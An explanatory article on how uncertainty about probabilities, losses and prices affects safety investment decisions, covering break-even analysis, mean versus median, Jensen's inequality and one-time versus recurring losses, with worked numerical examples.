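# When uncertainty about probabilities and costs changes a safety investment decision

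## Expected cost, whole-life cost and uncertain inputs

A safety investment is spending on a measure that makes a harmful event less likely, such as a sprinkler system, a second braking circuit, or an extra round of testing before a product goes on sale. Analysts often judge such spending by expected cost. They add the price of the measure to the losses that may still occur, each weighted by its probability, and compare the total with the expected losses without the measure.

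The sum is easy to calculate, but its inputs are mostly estimates. Nobody knows exactly how likely the event is, how much damage it would do, or how well the measure would work. New evidence that changes the best estimate of an input can clearly change the choice. It is less obvious whether new doubts can also change the choice if they only widen the margin around the best estimate.

### The decision

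Call the measure the safeguard and the harmful event the incident. Four numbers describe the choice: the safeguard's price *c*, the probability *p* of an incident without it, the loss *L* if an incident happens, and the safeguard's effectiveness *e*, meaning the fraction of the incident probability that it removes. The expected cost of an option is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. With at most one incident, the two options compare as follows:

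Do nothing: *pL*

Buy the safeguard: *c* + (1 − *e*)*pL*

Buying has the lower expected cost when *c* is less than *epL*, the expected loss that the safeguard prevents. The two options have equal expected cost when *p* equals *c*/(*eL*), the break-even probability.

For a safeguard that costs 1.2 million, removes 60% of the incident probability, and guards against a loss of 100 million, the break-even incident probability is 1.2/(0.6 × 100), or 2%. If the incident probability is 1%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 1.0 million, while buying the safeguard has an expected cost of 1.6 million, which is the price plus 0.4 million of remaining expected loss. At 3%, buying has the lower expected cost, at 2.4 million compared with 3.0 million for doing nothing.

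### Whole-life cost

The figure of 1.2 million has to cover more than the invoice. Safeguards need upkeep, and for long-lived systems such as buildings and aircraft fleets, as Goh, Newnes and colleagues (2010), in *Uncertainty in Through-Life Costing*, report from earlier work, operation and support may make up as much as 75% of the total cost. Whole-life cost takes in everything an option costs over its life (purchase, upkeep, expected losses), discounted to today. Engineers also call it life-cycle cost or through-life cost, with small differences of emphasis. Marshall (1988), in *Techniques for Treating Uncertainty and Risk*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes it as a discounted sum:

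Whole-life cost = Σ (*Cₜ* − *Bₜ*)/(1 + *i*)*ᵗ*, for *t* = 0 to *N*

Here *Cₜ* and *Bₜ* are the costs and benefits in year *t*, *i* is the discount rate and *N* is the number of years in the study. Discounting gives later payments less weight. If the safeguard costs 860,000 to install and 40,000 a year to maintain for ten years, the maintenance has a present value of about 340,000 at a discount rate of 3%, and the total cost is about 1.2 million. The incident probability must then cover the same ten years, and the 100 million loss must be in present value.

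Doing nothing also has a whole-life cost. *Life Cycle Costing Manual for the Federal Energy Management Program* (Kneifel and Webb, 2025), NIST's current manual for US federal buildings, gives the example of buying ten storm windows for a ranger's house. The windows cost $2,000. Over 20 years, the house has a whole-life cost of $26,344 with them and $27,944 without them, nearly all of it for heating, so they are worth buying. The calculation for a safeguard has the same form, except that most of the cost of doing nothing is a loss that will probably never occur.

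### Mean and spread

Suppose an engineer thinks the incident probability is equally likely to be 1.2%, 1.5% or 1.8%. The mean (the probability-weighted average) and the median (the value with as much probability above it as below) are both 1.5%. A common measure of spread, or how widely the values are scattered, is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The table compares this narrow estimate with three others.

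| Estimate | Equally plausible values of *p* | Mean | Median | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow | 1.2%, 1.5%, 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.24 |
| Wide | 0.5%, 1.5%, 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.82 |
| Skewed | 0.2%, 0.3%, 4.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.77 |
| Raised top | 0.5%, 1.5%, 5.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 2.16 |

A mean-preserving spread makes the plausible values more spread out without changing their mean. The move from the narrow estimate to the wide one is a clear example. The move from narrow to skewed is also an example, but it is harder to recognize because two of the values fall while the third rises just enough to keep the mean the same.

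Moving from the wide estimate to the one with the raised top increases the mean from 1.5% to 2.5%, past the break-even probability, so it is not a mean-preserving spread. The engineer has only admitted a worse worst case, which most people would describe as becoming less certain. If the mean is the right number to use for *p*, buying the safeguard has an expected cost of 2.2 million, against 2.5 million for doing nothing. This is a reversal, meaning a change in an input's mean or spread that changes which option is best, and the change in the mean is enough to explain it. Arguments that "uncertainty" justifies a safeguard often involve a similar change, so it is worth checking whether the mean has moved before attributing the reversal to the spread.

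The phrase "best estimate" can obscure whether a figure is a mean or a median. Marshall's glossary gives "typical" value as another name for the mean. This is harmless for the narrow and wide estimates but very misleading for the skewed one, where a typical value is about 0.3% and the mean is five times as large.

### Chance and ignorance

Even if the engineer knew that the incident probability was exactly 1.5%, the loss would still be either zero or 100 million, and no further study of the probability would settle which. Goh and colleagues describe the usual engineering distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is inherent variability that more measurement cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better measurement or expert judgement can reduce it. In this example, the uncertainty about whether the incident will occur, given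 its probability, is aleatory, and the uncertainty about the probability itself is epistemic. Goh and colleagues add that some researchers doubt whether anyone can separate the two in practice.

A probability already expresses uncertainty, but an engineer can also be uncertain about the probability itself. The unknown may be a frequency. Among all plants built to the same design, some fraction will have an incident, and the engineer does not know the fraction. The engineer may also lack a fact about the plant. Suppose the engineer would put the probability at 4% if a certain weld were known to be cracked and at 0.25% if it were known to be sound, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance of a crack. The engineer's probability today is the weighted average, 1.5%, but an inspection could show which of the two figures applies. In both cases, the spread in *p* is a spread over the figures the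 engineer might state with better information.

Where records exist, a larger sample can reduce the uncertainty about a probability without changing the estimate itself. Goh and colleagues give the standard error of an observed frequency, a measure of how far it is likely to lie from the true one, as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. Three incidents in 200 comparable plants suggest a probability of 1.5% with a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, so the true value could easily be above the 2% break-even. With 150 incidents in 10,000 plants the frequency is again 1.5%, but the standard error is 0.12 points, and 2% lies about four standard errors away. The formula doesn't help with an incident that has never happened, so the spread has to be estimated by judgement.

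The safeguard's price can be just as uncertain. Goh and colleagues cite an error range of −30% to +50% for estimates made at the conceptual design stage, narrowing to −5% to +15% once detailed design begins. With the early range, the safeguard priced at 1.2 million may cost between 0.84 and 1.8 million, which puts the break-even probability between 1.4% and 3.0%. They also cite a RAND Corporation analysis of 44 US defence projects that found a systematic tendency to underestimate costs. A buyer who knows of such a tendency should raise the mean estimate of the price as well as widen the range around it.

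### Standard guidance on uncertain inputs

The main written guidance for building economists on this problem is the *Standard Guide for Selecting Techniques for Treating Uncertainty and Risk* (2020) from ASTM, a technical standards body. The guide dates from 1990 and refers readers to Marshall's report for a fuller treatment. It defines uncertainty as a state of knowledge about the inputs, "risk exposure" as the probability that a project turns out worse than targeted or expected, and "risk attitude" as the decision-maker's willingness to gamble. It recommends no single technique, because the choice depends on the data, money and expertise available and the size of the investment relative to the institution's portfolio, among other things.

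Break-even analysis is the simplest of the techniques. The analyst fixes every input but one and solves for the value at which benefits equal costs. In Marshall's example, energy-saving equipment saves $20,000 and needs $2,500 of maintenance and $1,000 of replacements, all in present value, so a buyer can pay up to $16,500 for it and still recover the money. The same method works on any input of the safeguard decision. If the incident probability is 1.5%, the safeguard breaks even at a price of 0.9 million or, with the price held fixed, at an effectiveness of 80%. Marshall cautions that a break-even value doesn't include probabilities, so the buyer still has to judge how likely the input is to fall on the side of that value where the decision changes.

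Sensitivity analysis means recalculating the result with different values for one or more inputs, typically pessimistic, expected and optimistic values. Marshall illustrates it with a time clock that switches off heating and cooling equipment when a building is empty. Depending on how fast energy prices rise, the ratio of benefits to costs might be 0.8, 2.0 or 4.0. A ratio below 1.0 means that the clock loses money, and he concludes that accepting it "could lead to an inefficient outcome". That conclusion is correct but weak, because the mean ratio is above 1.0 whenever the pessimistic case has a probability below five in six, however the remaining probability is split between the other two cases. Marshall calls the findings of sensitivity analysis ambiguous because they leave out how likely each case is. He also passes on a warning that combining all the pessimistic inputs, or all the optimistic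 ones, produces scenarios that would hardly ever occur.

Simulation estimates how likely different results are. The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution. A computer then draws one value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this, typically 500 to 1,000 times according to Marshall. The results show, among other things, the chance that the investment loses money.

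An option with a high chance of losing money can still be the right choice for a risk-neutral decision maker, meaning one who values a gamble at its expected money value. In another of Marshall's examples, a state energy office must pick one of six packages of energy-saving work for two public buildings. He treats the office as risk neutral, so it picks the package with the highest expected net benefits, $900,000. That package costs $4.8 million and returns $7.0 million with probability 0.5, $4.5 million with probability 0.4 and $4.0 million with probability 0.1, so it has a 50% chance of losing money. Another package has only a 10% chance of a loss, but its expected net benefits are $400,000.

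Unlike that office, some buyers dislike risk, and the mean-variance criterion is meant for them. Under this rule, an option is better if it has a higher mean return, or a lower mean cost, and a lower standard deviation. The criterion gives no ranking when the two measures disagree, as they do for the safeguard at an incident probability of 1.5%. Doing nothing has the lower mean cost, 1.5 million against 1.8 million, but its standard deviation is about 12.2 million, against 7.7 million with the safeguard. The buyer then has to decide how much extra expected cost to accept for a less variable outcome. In Marshall's view, a risk-neutral buyer can skip that step and maximize net benefits.

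All of these techniques help a buyer see that an input may lie on the other side of break-even, but this alone may not be a reason to change the decision. Suppose a buyer holds the narrow estimate, 1.2% to 1.8%, and declines the safeguard because the mean is below 2%. An adviser then persuades the buyer that the wide estimate, 0.5% to 2.5%, better reflects the uncertainty. A sensitivity analysis now crosses the break-even value, and at 2.5% doing nothing costs 0.3 million more than buying, so the decision to decline could be wrong. But the mean is the same, so a buyer who must choose today on expected cost alone has so far been given no reason to change the decision. A buyer who can pay for a test before choosing may have a reason to do something different, and so may one who dreads a single loss of 100 million more than its expected value.

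## Why only the mean counts when cost is linear in the inputs

The buyer who swapped the narrow estimate for the wide one had no reason to change the decision, because the expected saving from the safeguard rises linearly with the incident probability. Each extra percentage point of *p* adds 0.6 million to the saving, whatever the starting value. If the plausible values spread further apart around the same mean, the extra saving at the higher values cancels the lost saving at the lower ones, and the average saving does not change. The same is true of the other three inputs, under conditions that a short derivation shows.

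### Deriving the expected net saving

The net saving is the cost of doing nothing minus the cost of buying the safeguard. *E*[*x*] is the mean of an uncertain quantity *x*.

1. Average over whether the incident happens. For known inputs, the expected net saving is *epL* − *c*, the expected loss that the safeguard prevents minus its price.
2. Average over the uncertain inputs. The mean of a difference is the difference of the means, so the result is *E*[*epL*] − *E*[*c*].
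3. Split the product. If the inputs are independent, meaning that learning one would tell the buyer nothing about the others, then *p* has the same mean whatever values *e* and *L* take. The buyer can therefore replace *p* with its mean, then do the same for *e* and *L*, which gives *E*[*epL*] = *E*[*e*] × *E*[*p*] × *E*[*L*].
4. Choose. Buying is better if *E*[*e*] × *E*[*p*] × *E*[*L*] − *E*[*c*] is above zero.

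The last expression contains four means and nothing else. A mean-preserving spread in any input leaves it unchanged, however large the spread.

Suppose the buyer gives equal chances to two values of each input: an effectiveness of 30% or 90%, an incident probability of 0.5% or 2.5%, a loss of 20 or 180 million, and a price of 0.8 or 1.6 million. The means are 60%, 1.5%, 100 million and 1.2 million. The sixteen combinations give net savings between −1.57 million and +3.25 million, with an average of −0.3 million, so the buyer declines. A buyer who knew that every input equalled its mean would get the same −0.3 million and would also decline.

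Each step relies on at least one condition.

| Condition | Where the derivation uses it |
| --- | --- |
| The buyer is risk neutral | Steps 1 and 2, which average costs |
| At most one incident can happen | Step 1, which writes the prevented loss as *epL* |
| The buyer has one probability distribution over the inputs and is willing to average over it | Step 2 |
| The price is subtracted from the benefit and doesn't divide it | Step 2 |
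| The inputs are independent | Step 3 |
| The buyer chooses once, before learning anything more | Step 4 |

Independence between the inputs is the easiest condition to overlook. If the plants most likely to have an incident are also the ones where it would do the most damage, the mean of probability times damage is larger than the mean probability times the mean damage. Independence isn't needed when only one input is uncertain.

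The condition on the price fails when a buyer has a fixed budget and wants as many units as possible. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *In Cost-Effectiveness Analyses, when should we take the Expected Value?*, gives the example of a factory whose bednets will all cost either $0.01 or $1.99 each, with equal probability. A budget of $1 million buys either 100 million nets or about half a million, so the average is about 50 million. Using the mean cost of $1 gives only one million, because the number of nets is the budget divided by the cost, which isn't linear in the cost.

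A formula can also be linear in one input and not in another, so an analyst has to check each input separately. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, compare three protection systems with different load capacities. The loss is a cost factor multiplied by the amount by which the load exceeds the system's capacity, so it is linear in the cost factor, and only the mean of that factor counts. The loss isn't linear in the load, because it is zero for any load below capacity. At the mean load of about 8.1 and the mean capacities of 10, 12 and 14, no system has any loss, and the cheapest, at 13 million euros, looks best. When Straub and colleagues include the spread in load and capacity, the cheapest system has an expected loss of 5.3 million euros, and the best choice is the second system, which costs 15 million and has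 an expected loss of 0.8 million.

### The probability to use for a single event

Step 2 replaces an uncertain probability with its mean. Howard (1988) argues in *Uncertainty about Probability* that consistency requires the mean, "not the median as is sometimes suggested". An engineer who thinks *p* is most likely 0.25% may still feel that 0.25% is the right figure to use.

Howard starts from the idea that a probability describes what someone knows about an event. To be uncertain about a probability is then to be uncertain about a number that would be definitive, in the sense that the person would adopt it as the probability on learning it. The ordinary rules of probability do the rest. The chance of an incident is the chance that the definitive number takes each value, multiplied by the chance of an incident given that value, added up over all the values:

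P(incident) = Σ P(*p* = *x*) × *x* = *E*[*p*]

The cracked weld example shows why the median is the wrong figure to use. Among 3,000 plants in the same position, about 1,000 would have cracked welds, and 4% of those, or 40, would have an incident. Of the 2,000 plants with sound welds, 0.25%, or 5, would have one. The total is 45 incidents, or 1.5% of the plants, which matches the mean. An engineer who used the median, 0.25%, would expect only seven or eight.

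The buyer pays for incidents, and the average number of incidents depends on the mean. As an estimate, the median has the smallest average distance from the true value, but that distance doesn't determine what the buyer pays.

Howard's example is the failure of nuclear power plants. *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2015) frames his decision as a choice between licensing a plant and refusing the licence. A licensed plant that runs properly brings society a benefit *a*. If it fails, which has probability *p*, society also bears a large cost, here called *F*. Without the plant, society gets a benefit *b*. The expected value of licensing is *a* − *pF*, so licensing is better when *p* is below (*a* − *b*)/*F*. If a plant that runs properly is worth 2 billion more than the alternative and a failure costs 200 billion, the break-even failure probability is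 1%. Under the skewed estimate (0.2%, 0.3% or 4.0%), a regulator who used the median of 0.3% would license the plant, but one who used the mean of 1.5% would refuse, because the expected failure cost of 3 billion is more than the 2 billion gained.

*Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), applies the same rule to a coin that may not be fair. The total probability of a given number of heads is the average of its probabilities at each plausible value of the coin's bias, weighted by how plausible each value is.

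The spread does affect the probability of several events together. Howard shows that the probability of *r* occurrences in *n* exchangeable trials, meaning trials whose order makes no difference, depends on the first *n* moments of the definitive number *p*, which are the means of *p*, *p*², and so on up to *pⁿ*. For two plants that share the same unknown *p*, the probability that both fail is the mean of *p*². This is 0.023% under the narrow estimate and 0.054% under the skewed one, although both have a mean of 1.5%. The failure of one plant is therefore evidence about the other. Under the narrow estimate, a first failure raises the probability for the second plant from 1.5% to 1.54%. Under the skewed estimate, it raises it to about 3.6%, because a failure makes it much more likely that 4.0% is the right figure. Howard gives a numerical nuclear example with the same pattern.

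Only the mean counts for a buyer who protects many plants if each failure costs the same amount and the buyer has to decide about all the plants at once. The expected number of failures among *n* plants is *n* × *E*[*p*], where *E*[*p*] is the mean failure probability, whether or not the plants share the same unknown probability. The spread of *p* starts to matter if two failures cost more than twice as much as one, or if the buyer can add safeguards after seeing the first failure.

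Some theorists have objected that uncertainty about a probability makes no sense, since a probability is supposed to express uncertainty already. Mosleh and Bier (1996), in *Uncertainty about probability*, answer by distinguishing two sources of this uncertainty. The first is uncertainty about events on which the probability depends, such as a crack in the weld, and this is consistent with the subjective theory of probability. The second is imprecision in a person's own judgement, as when an engineer can't say whether 1% or 2% better expresses what she believes. They argue that this appears not to fit the theory's axioms as they stand. Howard's argument is most secure for the first source. To apply it to the second, the engineer has to be willing to treat the candidate figures as if they were facts she could learn, and to give them weights.

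### Utility functions for which only means matter

The derivation assumed a risk-neutral buyer, but it doesn't need that assumption for the incident probability and the effectiveness. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the decision-maker, and an expected-utility maximizer picks the option with the highest average utility. Even if a loss of 100 million is more than a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1 million, the average still weights each outcome's utility by its probability, so expected utility remains linear in the probability.

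Borgonovo and colleagues consider a decision-maker who has several candidate models of a plant, each with its own failure probability. Averaging the expected utility over the models ranks the options in the same order as using the average probability. If a failure has a utility of 0 and safe operation a utility of 1, the plant's expected utility is its mean probability of success. They point out that a decision-maker who averages this way is neutral to uncertainty about which model is true, and that some people may reasonably want to be averse to that uncertainty, especially when the risk is catastrophic.

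A buyer who dreads large losses might count the 100 million loss as if it were 160 million, and smaller sums at face value. This lowers the break-even incident probability from 2% to 1.25%, so the buyer now buys the safeguard at a mean of 1.5%. The spread in *p* still doesn't affect the decision, which is the same under the narrow, wide and skewed estimates. A spread in the size of the loss can change it, because this buyer's utility isn't linear in money.

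Bier (1993), in *When uncertainty is irrelevant to expected utility decision making*, shows that for broad classes of utility functions, uncertainty is irrelevant and only mean values count. For other broad classes, she shows that a rational decision-maker can care how uncertain a probability is. Mosleh and Bier say that uncertainty about a probability is potentially relevant whenever the expected value of the performance measure is nonlinear in that probability. The expected cost of one incident is linear in the incident's probability, so only the mean probability counts. Uncertainty could matter for the chance that two plants of the same design both fail, because that chance varies with the square of each plant's failure probability, *p*².

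Bier adds that even a valid dislike of uncertain probabilities may not change the decision, because ambiguity can lower a decision-maker's expected utility without changing which options are best. Suppose a cautious buyer responds to the wide estimate by using 1.8% instead of the mean of 1.5%. Doing nothing now appears to cost 1.8 million instead of 1.5 million, and buying appears to cost 1.92 million instead of 1.8 million. Both options look worse, but doing nothing still appears cheaper, so the buyer still declines.

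### Holding the median fixed

Widening an estimate around a fixed median can raise its mean, as it did for the estimate with the raised top. This happens easily with small probabilities because people tend to express doubt about them in factors, such as "about 1%, but it could be ten times higher or lower". Ten times higher adds 9 percentage points, while ten times lower removes only 0.9, so doubt that looks symmetrical raises the mean.

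The lognormal distribution is the usual model for estimates of this kind. A quantity is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Its mean is

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

In the table, the median incident probability stays at 1% while σ increases. The price is still 1.2 million, the effectiveness 60% and the loss 100 million.

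| σ | Middle 90% of plausible values | Median | Mean | Expected net saving from buying | Chance that *p* is above 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.44% to 2.3% | 1% | 1.13% | −0.52 million | 8% |
| 1.0 | 0.19% to 5.2% | 1% | 1.65% | −0.21 million | 24% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% to 11.8% | 1% | 3.08% | +0.65 million | 32% |

A buyer who uses the median declines the safeguard in every row, while one who uses the mean declines it in the first two rows and buys it in the third. The second buyer's decision changes at a σ of about 1.18, where the mean reaches the break-even value of 2%. The wider spread changes the decision only because it raises the mean. If σ rose from 0.5 to 1.5 with the mean fixed at 1.5%, the median would have to fall from about 1.3% to 0.5%, and the expected net saving would stay at −0.3 million.

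If the engineer really believes that the median is 1% and σ is 1.5, buying is the right decision on expected cost. But that decision depends heavily on the upper tail. The highest 5% of the plausible values, those above 11.8%, supply about 44% of the mean. A lognormal distribution also gives a small chance to probabilities above 100%, although counting those as 100% only lowers the mean to about 3.0%. An engineer who has thought hard about the middle of the range may have given the tail almost no thought, and much of the mean then depends on the choice of a lognormal shape. Getting a defensible mean from an expert is a separate problem.

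Some analysts use the median instead. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, the charity evaluator GiveWell worked with medians because extremely fat-tailed distributions produced "unrealistically high means". GiveWell was illustrating a way of reasoning and held that its qualitative points also applied to means. Using the median for an actual purchase would be a mistake. If the mean is unrealistic, so is the distribution that produced it, and the remedy is to correct the tail and recalculate the mean.

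The error from using the median instead of the mean depends on σ. One figure in the NRC slides shows a failure rate with a median of 4.6 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 7.8 in 100,000. If that distribution were lognormal, σ would be about 0.32 and the mean only 5% above the median, so the choice between them would rarely matter.

The opposite habit is to put in a high percentile to be "conservative". In the first row of the table, the 95th percentile is 2.3%, which is above break-even, so a buyer who used it would buy a safeguard that loses 0.52 million on average and have less money for better safeguards elsewhere. The US National Academies warn that basing decisions on either tail instead of the mean typically allocates scarce resources poorly.

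### Tornado diagrams and shares of simulation runs

Reports on uncertain investments often include a tornado diagram. The analyst moves one input at a time from its low value to its high value, keeps the others at their central values, and draws a bar for the resulting range. The widest bar goes at the top. For the buyer who was unsure about everything, the bars for the net saving are:

| Input | Low and high values | Net saving at each (millions) |
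| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 20 and 180 million | −1.02 and +0.42 |
| Incident probability | 0.5% and 2.5% | −0.90 and +0.30 |
| Effectiveness | 30% and 90% | −0.75 and +0.15 |
| Price | 0.8 and 1.6 million | +0.10 and −0.70 |

All four bars cross zero, so a large enough change in the mean of any one input would reverse the decision. The diagram is useful for deciding which estimates to check, but it is no reason for a buyer who has to choose today to use a figure other than the −0.3 million at the centre.

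A tornado diagram can also highlight the wrong input if the analyst plots the total cost of an option instead of the difference between options. Suppose the plant's running costs are somewhere between 30 and 50 million, and are the same with or without the safeguard. They would produce by far the widest bar for total cost but have no effect on the decision. Straub and colleagues make a similar point about three possible sites for a Swiss nuclear waste repository, where one criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the repository within a million years. Some factors may change that probability a great deal without changing which site is best, while factors with a smaller effect may be more likely to change the choice. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, observe that importance measures, the standard rankings of events by their contribution to risk, have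 the same limitation.

The share of simulation runs in which the safeguard pays for itself can be misleading, because it leaves out how much the buyer gains or loses in each run. People tend to read a share above 50% as favouring the purchase. In the last row of the lognormal table, the safeguard pays for itself in only 32% of runs, yet buying is better by 0.65 million on average. The buyer can never lose more than the price of 1.2 million, but comes out 5.9 million ahead on average if the incident probability, *p*, turns out to be 11.8%. The share can also be high when buying is the worse choice. If *p* has one chance in three of being 0.1% and two chances in three of being 2.2%, the safeguard pays for itself in 67% of runs. But the mean of *p* is 1.5%, and buying loses 0.3 million on average, because the gain at 2.2% is only 0.12 million and the loss at 0.1% is 1.14 million.

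In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen criticize measures based only on the probability that a decision will change. They argue that these measures can greatly overstate how sensitive a problem is, because the change in payoff is often small. Their alternative combines the probability of a change with the gain from it to estimate the value of learning more before choosing.

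The share also depends on what the analyst simulates. The figures above come from drawing a value of *p* and calculating the expected saving at that value. If the simulation also draws whether an incident happens, the safeguard pays for itself only in runs where it prevents one. With a mean incident probability of 3.08% and an effectiveness of 60%, that is fewer than 2% of runs, although buying the safeguard is still the correct decision.

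A risk-neutral buyer needs the average over the runs, and simulation is a good way to estimate it when the formula is too complicated to solve by hand. A long tail makes more runs necessary. For the lognormal estimate with σ at 1.5, the average over 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.28 percentage points around the mean of 3.08%, which is usually small enough to distinguish the mean from 2%. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and the simulation could easily give the wrong answer.

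The share of runs matters directly to a decision when the rule is to meet a limit. *Dealing with Uncertainty Rising Out of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Solomon, Nelson and Kastenberg, 1983), a RAND report for NRC staff, defines "confidence in risk" as a measure of how likely a goal or regulation is to be met. If a regulator required an incident probability below 2%, the lognormal estimate with σ at 1.5 would give 68% confidence that the plant complies without the safeguard. An owner who must show 95% confidence would then have to act, even if the mean were so low that the safeguard was not worth buying on expected cost.

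## When the spread alone changes the expected cost

Widening the spread of the inputs leaves the expected cost unchanged only if equal increases and decreases in an input have equal and opposite effects, and only if the inputs vary independently. Many real costs break one of these conditions. A warehouse can burn down only once, compound interest shrinks a distant loss much faster than in proportion to the interest rate, and the plants most likely to have an incident may also have the most to lose. A risk-neutral buyer who widens the spread while keeping every mean fixed may therefore find that the other option now costs less on average.

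### Jensen's inequality

When a cost or a saving is a curved function of an uncertain input, Jensen's inequality gives the direction in which the spread moves its average. If the function *f* is convex, meaning that its graph bends upwards like a bowl, then

*E*[*f*(*X*)] ≥ *f*(*E*[*X*])

If *f* is concave (bending downwards like a dome), the inequality is reversed. If *f* is a straight line, the two sides are equal.

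A straight line between two points on the curve shows why. If the two inputs are equally likely, the line's midpoint is the average result, and the point on the curve directly above or below it is the result at the mean input. The midpoint is above the curve when the curve is convex, like a bowl, and below it when the curve is concave, like a dome. Squaring is convex, so the squares of 2 and 8 average 34, while the square of their mean, 5, is only 25.

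For a moderate spread, the size of the change is roughly

*E*[*f*(*X*)] − *f*(*m*) ≈ ½ *f*″(*m*)σ²

Here *m* is the mean of the input, σ is its standard deviation, and *f*″(*m*), the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends at the mean.

As with tornado diagrams, the relevant curve is the one for net saving. It may bend, for example, because AI safety spending has diminishing returns. Fear of ruin changes how a buyer values costs but not the expected costs, and the buyer here is still risk neutral.

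### A loss that can happen only once

A company plans to use a warehouse for 30 years. A fire would destroy it, at a loss of 100 million, and the company would not rebuild. A safeguard that removes the hazard completely costs 60 million. If the fire probability is *q* in every year that the warehouse is still standing, then

P(fire within 30 years) = 1 − (1 − *q*)³⁰

| Annual probability *q* | Chance of a fire in 30 years | Average number of years at risk |
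| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 29.6 |
| 5% | 78.5% | 15.7 |
| 9.9% | 95.6% | 9.7 |

If the company knows that *q* is 5%, the expected loss without discounting is 78.5 million, so buying the safeguard saves 18.5 million on average. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, its mean is still 5%, but the chance of a fire is the average of 3.0% and 95.6%, which is 49.3%. The expected loss falls to 49.3 million, so buying the safeguard costs the company 10.7 million more on average than not buying it, and the company should decline.

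The chance of a fire equals the annual probability multiplied by the average number of years at risk. A higher annual probability shortens that time, because a warehouse that has burnt down can't burn again. Raising *q* from 5% to 9.9% therefore adds only 17 percentage points to the chance of a fire, while lowering it to 0.1% removes 76. Discounting lowers the expected losses but keeps the pattern. At a discount rate of 4%, the expected loss is 51.9 million if *q* is known and 36.0 million if it isn't, so a safeguard priced at 45 million would produce the same reversal.

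The spread matters even more for a safeguard that only reduces the hazard. Cutting the annual probability by 60% reduces the expected loss by 33.1 million if *q* is known to be 5%, but by only 13.6 million if *q* is either 0.1% or 9.9%. A fire is already unlikely at 0.1%, and at 9.9% the safeguard lowers the annual probability to about 4%, so the warehouse will probably still burn down within 30 years.

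These effects matter only when the risk over the whole period is high. In the running example, the incident probability is 1.5% over ten years, or about 0.15% a year. If the annual figure is equally likely to be zero or 0.3%, the ten-year probability falls from 1.49% to 1.48%, which reduces the expected cost of a 100 million loss by about 10,000. For rare incidents, an analyst can treat the curve as a straight line.

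The uncertainty about *q* also has to persist from year to year. Suppose the company knows that the fire probability is 0.1% in a wet year and 9.9% in a dry one, and that each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, regardless of earlier years. The warehouse then has a 95% chance of avoiding a fire in any given year, and the chance of a fire in 30 years is again 78.5%, rather than the 49.3% that results when the probability is unknown but the same every year.

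The expected cost is linear in the probability of a fire over the whole 30 years, even though it is not linear in the annual probability. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2020) derives the linear relationship for nuclear plants and other technologies whose useful life ends with a catastrophe. An expert who states a mean lifetime probability therefore gives the analyst all the information about the probability that the calculation requires. If the expert instead gives a mean annual probability and is unsure of it, converting it with the formula above gives a lifetime probability that is too high. In the warehouse example, the spread around 5% a year lowers the mean lifetime probability by 29 percentage points, which reverses the decision.

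### Losses that can recur

If the company rebuilds after each fire, and the new warehouse faces the same annual probability of fire, *q*, the expected number of fires in 30 years is 30*q*. Because this is linear in *q*, the expected number is 1.5 whether *q* is known to be 5% or is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%. Either way, the expected loss is 150 million and the company buys the safeguard.

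Val and Stewart (2005), in *Decision analysis for deteriorating structures*, build this distinction into the life-cycle cost of concrete structures. In their single-failure case, the structure fails at most once, and the present value of the loss depends on when:

Cost = *c*/(1 + *r*)*ᵗ*, with probability *P*(*t*) − *P*(previous inspection)

Here *c* is the cost of a failure today, *r* is the discount rate, *t* is the date of the inspection that finds the damage, and *P*(*t*) is the probability that the structure has failed by then. The cost is zero if no inspection finds a failure.

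In the multiple-failure case, the structure can fail again after each repair. Val and Stewart write each possible history as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each inspection, so nine inspections give 2⁹, or 512, histories. Because each repair returns the structure to its original condition, the probability of a history is a product of the probabilities for the successive intervals. They associate repeated failures with damage such as cracking and spalling, in which the concrete cover breaks away, and not normally with a loss of strength.

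Their worked example is a reinforced concrete structure on the coast with a 100-year service life. Salt corrodes the steel, and the concrete cover over it eventually spalls. The owner can choose a poor specification (25 MPa concrete with a 30 mm cover), a fair one (32 MPa and 50 mm) or a good one (40 MPa and 70 mm). With a discount rate of 4%, inspections every ten years and at most one failure, an owner who minimizes expected cost should stay with the poor specification if the fair one adds more than 26.9% to the construction cost and the good one adds more than 41.0%. The same limits apply to each structure in a group of identical ones, because the expected cost of *N* structures is *N* times the expected cost of one.

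Val and Stewart calculate the failure probabilities from a corrosion model and treat them as given, but their formulas can also be used when an owner is unsure of those probabilities. In the single-failure case, the formula for expected cost adds the probabilities, so only the mean of each one matters. In the multiple-failure case, the formula also multiplies them, so their spread matters too. With two inspections, if the structure has a probability *P*₁ of failing by the first and *P*₂ of having failed at least once by the second, the expected number of failures is *P*₂ + *P*₁². The square is the chance that the structure fails in the first interval and the repaired structure fails in the second.

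Suppose *P*₂ is 60%. If *P*₁ is known to be 30%, the expected number of failures, *P*₂ + *P*₁², is 0.69. If *P*₁ is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, its average is still 30%, but the expected number of failures rises to 0.73 because the average of *P*₁² is higher. For a warehouse with a constant annual probability *q*, *P*₂ is 2*q* − *q*² and *P*₁² is *q*², so the sum is 2*q*. The expected number of recurring losses then depends only on the average of *q*, not its spread, but the spread may matter for structures that age.

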